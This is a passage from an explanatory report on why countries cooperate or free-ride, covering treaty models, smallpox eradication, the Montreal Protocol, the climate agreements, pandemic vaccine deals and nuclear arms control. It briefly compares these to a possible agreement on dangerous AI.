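| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 97.5 | No outsiders |

Each of the three members stays because, if it left, the other two would stop cutting and it would gain nothing instead of 0.5. An outsider stays out because it already gains 3 without cutting and would gain only 1.5 as the fourth member.

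A larger treaty would lose members. If one of 50 members left, the other 49 would still gain 46.5 each by cutting, so they would keep cutting. The country that left would then gain 49 instead of 47.5. Others could leave for the same reason until only three members remained.

In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a payment divided by the benefit it gives each country. It doesn't depend on how many countries there are, so a stable number of three would be the same in a world of ten countries or two hundred. In the earlier example, where a payment costs 10 and gives every country 1, the stable number is eleven. Any one of the eleven would do better to leave if the other ten kept paying, but those ten would only break even, so they would stop.

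A three-member treaty achieves 3 per cent of what the 100 countries could gain together. All 100 would join if a cut cost 99.5, but each would then gain only 0.5. The model therefore predicts that countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

The limit remains even when countries deal with each other repeatedly, because they would be tempted to forgive one that cheats. When Barrett allows only punishments that the punishing countries would want to carry out, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation with these numbers is again three.

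The countries in this model are identical and can reward or punish one another only by cutting pollution or refusing to. Real countries have more options. Kováč and Schmidt found in 2017 that large treaties can hold if a defection would cause a harmful delay in reaching a long-term agreement. Countries can also reward or punish one another with trade and money, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

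### How Cold War rivals eradicated smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, which was still killing between 1.5 and 2 million people a year in the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from spreading at home by 1936, but travellers continued to bring in hundreds of cases a year. The historian Manela writes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Zhdanov argued one worldwide campaign would cost much less than vaccinating people in every country indefinitely.

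In 1959, WHO's member states approved the goal of eradicating smallpox, but little happened. WHO was preoccupied with malaria, and the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* reports that spending on smallpox was only about $500,000 a year in the early 1960s.

The United States became involved in smallpox eradication partly by chance. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a project to mark the United Nations' International Cooperation Year in 1965, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's image in poorer countries. American health officials asked for $35 million to fight smallpox and measles in West and Central Africa, five times what the government's aid agency had expected to spend, and were surprised to get all of it. Henderson and Klepac recall in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013) that many countries still thought eradication impossible. In 1966 WHO's governing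 assembly debated for three days before it approved $2.4 million a year for a global campaign, with two more votes than it needed.

Donald Henderson, an American, led the campaign against smallpox from 1967. The United States provided much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. The historian Erez Manela calls the campaign arguably the most successful case of superpower cooperation in the Cold War, and attributes the cooperation to the two countries' competition for influence in poorer countries.

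The early smallpox campaigns relied on mass vaccination, but outbreaks continued even in heavily vaccinated parts of India. After 1967, teams increasingly used surveillance and containment, which meant searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone nearby. A team that arrived in time could leave the virus with nobody new to infect. This worked because the rash was easy to recognise and infected people could not pass on the virus until they felt ill, which could take up to 17 days. Survivors were also immune, and no animals carried the virus.

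To find smallpox cases in Indonesia, workers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asked which houses had someone with it. In India, where official reports arrived too late or not at all, 130,000 health workers searched village by village and eventually house by house. They found the country's last case just over 18 months after the first search.

Henderson thought that a reliable vaccine mattered even more than containment. In 1967 perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccines intended for the campaign were seriously substandard. Independent laboratories began testing the vaccines, and by 1973 all of them met the required standard. A new forked needle needed a quarter of the usual dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance and containment.

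Smallpox was still spreading in 31 countries in 1967, but in only five by 1973. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, and in 1980 WHO declared the disease eradicated.

### What smallpox cost and saved

The campaign cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. The affected countries paid roughly $200 million. Another $98 million came from abroad, including $34 million from WHO's regular budget, to which all members must contribute.

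Eradicating smallpox saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Developing countries gained at least $1 billion of this, mainly because people no longer fell ill or died. Rich countries saved about $350 million because they could stop vaccinating. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, enough to recover its entire contribution every 26 days.

Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the benefits at 459 times the cost, counting only money from abroad as a cost. With the affected countries' own spending included, the benefits were about 150 times the cost.

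On these figures the United States would have come out ahead even if it had paid the whole $98 million, so free-riding should not have been a problem. But the campaign was short of money almost to the end. WHO's official history, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, quotes a memo that Henderson wrote in February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia. Money for the Ethiopian programme would run out in April or May, and he complained that the expected support was "simply not" arriving.

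In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concludes that eradicating smallpox was not inevitable, even though theory suggests that it should have been easy to pay for. He suspects that governments did not understand how much they stood to save.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Belgium banned CFCs in spray cans without waiting for a treaty.

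Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the protocol would do for the United States and compared this with what the same cuts would do if the country made them alone.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7 per cent | 10.3 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50 per cent | 49 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
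| Benefit to the United States (1985 dollars) | None | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States (1985 dollars) | None | $21 billion | $21 billion |

Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, but even the delay was worth 65 times what it cost. With the treaty, the benefit was 170 times the cost. Barrett believes every industrial country had good reason to ban these chemicals even if no others did. Developing countries had less to gain, partly because the ozone loss was worse near the poles and partly because darker skin gives more protection. If they stayed out of the treaty, factories could move there.

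The treaty therefore restricted its members' trade with outsiders in CFCs and in products that contained them. Trade restrictions can change the incentives in the 100-country model. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and any two countries that stop trading lose 0.05 each. If all the other countries are members, a country that leaves saves 1.5 on pollution cuts but loses 4.95 in trade. If none of the others are members, a country that joins loses 1.5 on pollution cuts and 4.95 in trade. Joining becomes the better choice once 65 others have joined.

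Trade restrictions can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The Montreal Protocol provided some of the assurance countries needed by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The threat is also easier to believe than a threat to resume polluting. In the example, each member loses only 0.05 by shutting out one country. Members of the real treaty had another reason to carry out the threat, because the restrictions made moving abroad less attractive to CFC producers.

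In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund had raised $1.6 billion by about 2006, and non-payment had not been a serious problem. Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty, and its original goal of halving the use of CFCs has expanded to phasing out almost 100 chemicals.

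The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, it should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep their current policies. Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

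### Was self-interest enough?

Self-interest explains much of both successes. Neither required people to value foreigners as much as compatriots, and the countries that paid got far more back. But smallpox also shows that countries can neglect such a good investment for years.

The potential savings from eradicating smallpox were already large in 1959. By 1967 the campaign had gained a proper budget, a dedicated office and the support of both superpowers, and progress became much faster. Some of the groundwork was older, as *Re-assessing the Foundations* points out. For example, health officials in the Americas had voted in 1950 to start a regional eradication effort. Still, leadership and organisation seem to have determined when the world took the opportunity.

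The role of science in protecting the ozone layer is hard to separate from that of self-interest, because governments could not know how much CFCs would harm their countries until chemists worked it out. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, which made the danger vivid. But governments signed the treaty before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

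Anomaly finds Barrett's explanation plausible but incomplete, and points out that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Cheap substitutes kept the cost of the treaty low, which is consistent with an explanation from self-interest, but they make it less certain that the trade restrictions were decisive. The effect of those restrictions is hard to measure, because countries rarely have to carry out a threat that works. The fund probably mattered too, since China and India joined only after the members had agreed to create it.

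Barrett accepts that leadership and a committed scientific community can help, but does not think they are enough when the payoffs are unfavourable. In the 1990s some delegates hoped to use the Montreal Protocol as a model for the climate talks in Kyoto. Barrett thought this could work only if the payoffs were similar, but cutting greenhouse gases was far more expensive than replacing CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

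## Where free-riding has defeated agreements

Replacing CFCs was cheap enough that a rich country could gain by doing it alone. Acting alone is much harder to justify for greenhouse gases, because cutting them costs more and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Governments have tried to overcome this problem first with binding targets and then with voluntary pledges.

### Kyoto's binding targets

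The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to bring their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. The European Union had to cut by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent, and Canada and Japan by 6 per cent. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits, because rich countries had caused most of the emissions up to then and could better afford to cut.

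The United States, then the largest emitter, never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Months before the negotiators finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

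Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, but its emissions rose, and in December 2011 it announced that it would leave. It faced no penalty for leaving, while staying would have meant buying emission credits from abroad, which its government estimated would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But governments had not yet negotiated the targets for that period, so that country could hold out for an easy one or refuse to accept any. Japan and Russia took no new target when the second period began in 2013.

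The countries that stayed in met their targets, but this is limited evidence of success. Russia and Ukraine were far below their limits because their heavy industry had collapsed in the early 1990s, and other countries could buy credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Worldwide, emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

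### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own target. Each must submit a new pledge every five years and report on its progress. It has no legal duty to achieve what it pledged, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. Almost every country joined, as the treaty model in the previous section would predict for an agreement that demands so little.

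Many governments have been slow even to submit their climate targets. Health Policy Watch reported that only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline. By October 2026 about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compared these pledges with the emissions cuts needed to keep warming as little above 1.5°C as possible and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

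| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | −18 per cent | −45 per cent |
| If countries keep all their new pledges | −5 to −8 per cent | −11 to −15 per cent |

Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). So governments have promised too little, and their policies fall short of what they promised.

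PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* gives a lower estimate for pledges a year earlier, 2.3 to 2.5°C. The American withdrawal probably explains part of the rise. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* dates the exit to January 2026, and the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* puts its effect at 0.1°C. The United States had already left once, in 2020, and rejoined in 2021, and it faced no penalty for either exit.

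The annual climate talks run by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on their main text. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and other participants may well assign blame differently. Governments did reach smaller decisions on finance and on adapting to climate change.

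### Has Paris bent the curve?

UNEP says the Paris Agreement has played a key role in lowering projections of warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports, although 0.1°C of the drop came from a change in method.

Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year to an average of 0.8 per cent since 2016. At the old rate, emissions would have reached about 63 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly 5 billion more than they did. UNEP, in text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), adds that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted, and that climate policies have had real effects.

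It is hard to say how much of this is due to Paris. The price of solar panels was already falling quickly before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. Once a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, a country will build it for its own benefit, so there is no longer a free-rider problem for that part of its emissions. Paris may have helped by convincing investors that many governments would keep buying.

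The curve has bent, but emissions have not clearly begun to fall. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5°C.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Fear of a catastrophe might get countries to cooperate where treaty penalties have not. If everyone knew exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster, each country could see that its own contribution might decide the outcome. Economists and biologists have tested this idea with games played for real money.

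Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2008. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. Each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, one in ten did when it was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

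Missing the target was sensible when the risk was 10 per cent. A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20, while a student in a group that paid nothing would keep €36 on average. At a risk of 90 per cent, members of a group that paid nothing would keep only €4 each on average, yet half the groups still missed the target. The students could see one another's payments but could not discuss a plan.

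In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost about €15. The students first proposed a group total and pledged a personal amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how much to give.

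| Chips needed | Loss if the group fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Somewhere from €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | Somewhere from €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Suppose the group needs 150 chips to prevent a disaster and the nine other players give 15 each. You can complete the total for €6. If you give nothing, you save €6 but lose €15 in the disaster, and another 75 cents because the group contributes 15 fewer chips. The threshold makes this an assurance game, in which nobody gains by holding back if the others contribute, and the pledges give players the trust they need to do so. Players who do not know whether they will lose €10 or €20 still know how many chips will prevent the loss.

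When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to you, and the chip also pays you 5 cents. But the chip costs €1, because the group would have only 100 chips even if all ten players bought all their cheap ones. You therefore do better to keep your euro, although the chip is worth €2 to the group, which puts the players back in a prisoner's dilemma. If everybody had given their full 20 chips, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had given any.

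By the same arithmetic, scientists would have to narrow the range to less than about 16 chips before the reduction in risk repays a player for an expensive chip. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. No group avoided the disaster when the range was 30 or 20 chips wide, but four in ten groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

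Hurlstone and colleagues also ran a ten-round version of Milinski's game with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. Nine of ten groups gave at least $120 when they knew this was the threshold, but only three of ten did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Other groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven of those ten reached $120, though with so few groups the improvement could be due to chance. Only two reached $132, or $22 a person, the total that was certain to meet the threshold.

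Nobody knows exactly where the climate's thresholds lie. An agreement to stop short of dangerous AI would face a similar problem, since researchers cannot say how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

### How far students resemble states

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment made promises much like those countries made under the Paris Agreement. When the loss was fixed but the threshold for avoiding it was uncertain, a group had to give 200 chips to be sure of avoiding it. On average, the students proposed a group total of 166, pledged 158 between them and gave 77. When the threshold and the loss were both known, 98 per cent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged.

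But the students in these games, unlike governments, had equal wealth and faced the same loss, which arrived within the hour. Countries differ in wealth, in how much they have polluted and in how exposed they are, and much of the harm will fall on people who are not yet born. Hurlstone and colleagues review experiments that add these differences one at a time. In one, a computer made the three poor players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the three rich players paid nothing. The rich went on paying much less afterwards unless players could announce what they intended to give, and groups that could make these announcements succeeded far more often.

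Governments also have to win approval at home, as the Senate's vote on Kyoto showed. But they deal with one another for decades and can offer money or restrict trade, which the students could not do.

The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the odds of any real treaty. The contrast between known and unknown thresholds is more reliable, because researchers have found it in several experiments and it follows from the payoffs. Warnings about an uncertain threshold can still be useful. Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

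### Vaccines in 2021

Preventing a pandemic is a public good, but a vaccine dose is not, because a dose given to one person can't be given to another. This made cooperation especially difficult in 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce.

Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers before anyone knew which Covid-19 vaccines would work. Ordering several kinds was prudent, but it also meant those governments would be supplied first. Canada reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over. In January 2021 WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25 doses in total.

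WHO and its partners had created COVAX to prevent this. Countries would pool their purchases and share the doses in proportion to population, until every country could protect its most vulnerable people. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but didn't reach its first billion until mid-January 2022.

COVAX depended on rich countries, which needed it least. Governments that could afford their own vaccine contracts kept them, so COVAX had to compete with its richest members for supplies. It also relied heavily on one manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 when infections surged at home. Ministers who gave doses away would have had to explain the decision to voters still waiting for their own.

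### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It is not yet in force, and countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits.

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen quickly, and poorer countries, which may be the first to have them, want a share of the resulting products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO about 20 per cent of their production of pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

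Reciprocity gives both sides a reason to take part, but one side would have to deliver first. A country hands over its samples at the start of an outbreak and must trust other countries to release vaccines months later, when those countries' own citizens are demanding them.

Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. According to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026), a seventh round of talks ended in July without a breakthrough. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who an advisory group should report to.

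The ninth round ended in November, again without agreement, though a Brazilian ambassador spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that members reaffirmed the new deadline of May 2027.

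### How well treaties work in general

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of treaties' measured effects in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results.

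The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a treaty appears to raise trade by 10 per cent with a standard error of 4, its Z-statistic is 2.5. If another appears to cut child labour by 1 percentage point with a standard error of 2, its Z-statistic is 0.5. A Z-statistic above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

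Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. The reviewers found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* notes that the Kyoto Protocol did less well than the trade and finance treaties. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

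One explanation for the success of trade treaties is that they make free-riding difficult. Their main benefits go to members, who can raise tariffs on a country that cheats. Exporters who would suffer from those tariffs press their own government to comply. Under a climate treaty, members cannot withhold the benefits of a stable climate from a country that cheats.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. If that is right, finding out that a country has cheated achieves little unless it then faces a penalty. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the review as a reason to doubt that a vaccine treaty without enforcement would work, but still calls such a treaty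 essential.

Smaller negotiations also seemed to produce stronger treaties. In an interview with Nautilus, one of the researchers mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries. Effects were larger when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which may mean that negotiating itself changes how governments behave.

There are good reasons not to read the review as a scorecard:

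- A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how much the effect mattered. Studies of trade have plentiful data, so they can detect small changes that a study of torture or war would miss.
- Averages treat treaties as if they were equally important. One agreement that saves the ozone layer could outweigh dozens that do nothing.
- Researchers have measured the effects of only a tiny share of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and a lack of measured effects may reflect a lack of good studies. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the evidence must improve.
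- Some treaties have almost no non-members to compare with. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it is hard to know what would have happened without it.

The reviewers' published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, includes separate comparisons by policy area, type of outcome and study design to address some of these problems. But these comparisons cannot remove the bias that arises because governments choose which treaties to join and what to put in them. Governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. Adding sanctions to a treaty that governments find burdensome might deter them from joining.

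## How rivals have limited dangerous weapons

Poirier and Hoffman's review found no measurable benefit overall from security treaties, but rivals keep negotiating them. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Many of the governments that signed these agreements thought they might one day fight each other. They could still gain from limiting weapons, because weapons are expensive and a rival's response often cancels the advantage. But a country that keeps its promise while its rival secretly arms may lose far more than it saved on weapons.

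### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up the roughly half a dozen it had. Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work worldwide that could lead to weapons, and would license and inspect everything else, such as research reactors. No country could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for. Some proposals for an international AI agency borrow from this design.

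Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, also wanted swift punishment. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year. He therefore insisted that no member of the Security Council be able to veto action against a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that put the steps in a different order.

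| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early step | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international authority | National governments |
| Who punishes violators | Other countries, without a veto | Each country, under its own laws |

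Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal where its uranium was while the United States went on making bombs. The United States could then abandon the process after learning a great deal and giving up little. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that his own government wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

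Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have taken the larger risk, because it would have given up its bombs within months with little assurance that nobody else was building any. According to OSTI's *International Control*, American leaders thought they needed the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe, because American forces were shrinking quickly.

The Soviet government also expected to be judged unfairly, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could use its veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

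### Could the plan have succeeded?

Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, called the failure of the Baruch Plan "a tragedy of mutual distrust". On that reading, the American and Soviet governments were in an assurance game, and better diplomacy might have saved the plan. Baruch insisted, for example, that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. Wallace pointed out that a veto would hardly matter, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, whatever the Security Council decided.

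Soviet records make this reading harder to believe. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent international inspection, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for leaving it out. Holloway does not take this as evidence that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. If so, Stalin was playing a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not have changed his choice.

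Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes was probably enough to make the plan fail. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, the two governments were quarrelling over Europe and Iran, and many American officials saw no hurry because they thought the Soviet Union was years away from a bomb. Only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides, might have changed the result. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Their explanation still seems the better one, because neither government was willing to accept the risk it was asking the other to take.

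### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers found it easier to agree on limits that applied mainly to other countries. By the 1960s both had thousands of warheads, and neither wanted more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty also gives each country some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb.

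Governments declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have and where it is. IAEA inspectors check these declarations by taking their own measurements, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. They aim to notice promptly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes that no international body before the IAEA had gained so much control through a voluntary agreement, and attributes this to governments' strong fear of nuclear war.

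The method can easily miss a factory that a country hasn't declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty but hid much of its weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

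The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, and many countries never had much use for them. But without inspections, a government willing to go without the bomb would have had less reason to believe its neighbours were doing so too.

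The promise to disarm has caused more trouble. The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on criticising Iran's nuclear programme. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The treaty and its inspections remain in force without a final document, but other countries have less reason to accept tighter inspections if the nuclear powers won't discuss their own disarmament.

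### How START counted warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, after decades of building weapons against each other. It limited each side's long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads they carried. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

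Both treaties combined several kinds of evidence. Each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The two governments also exchanged lists of their weapons and told each other when they moved or destroyed one. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1991 treaty dealt with this mainly by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and using inspections to check that missiles carried no more. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, New START was the first treaty to provide for counting the actual warheads on a missile.

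An inspection team arrived at short notice and chose a missile. The hosts opened its nose, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath. If the count didn't match the declaration, they had evidence of a violation.

Even a few checks of this kind can discourage cheating. Suppose a country secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten. A single random check has a 10 per cent chance of finding one, but ten checks have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

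### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. American officials could no longer check properly, so they could judge only that Russia "may have" slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

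In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. His government says future arms control must include China (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). China has long refused to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

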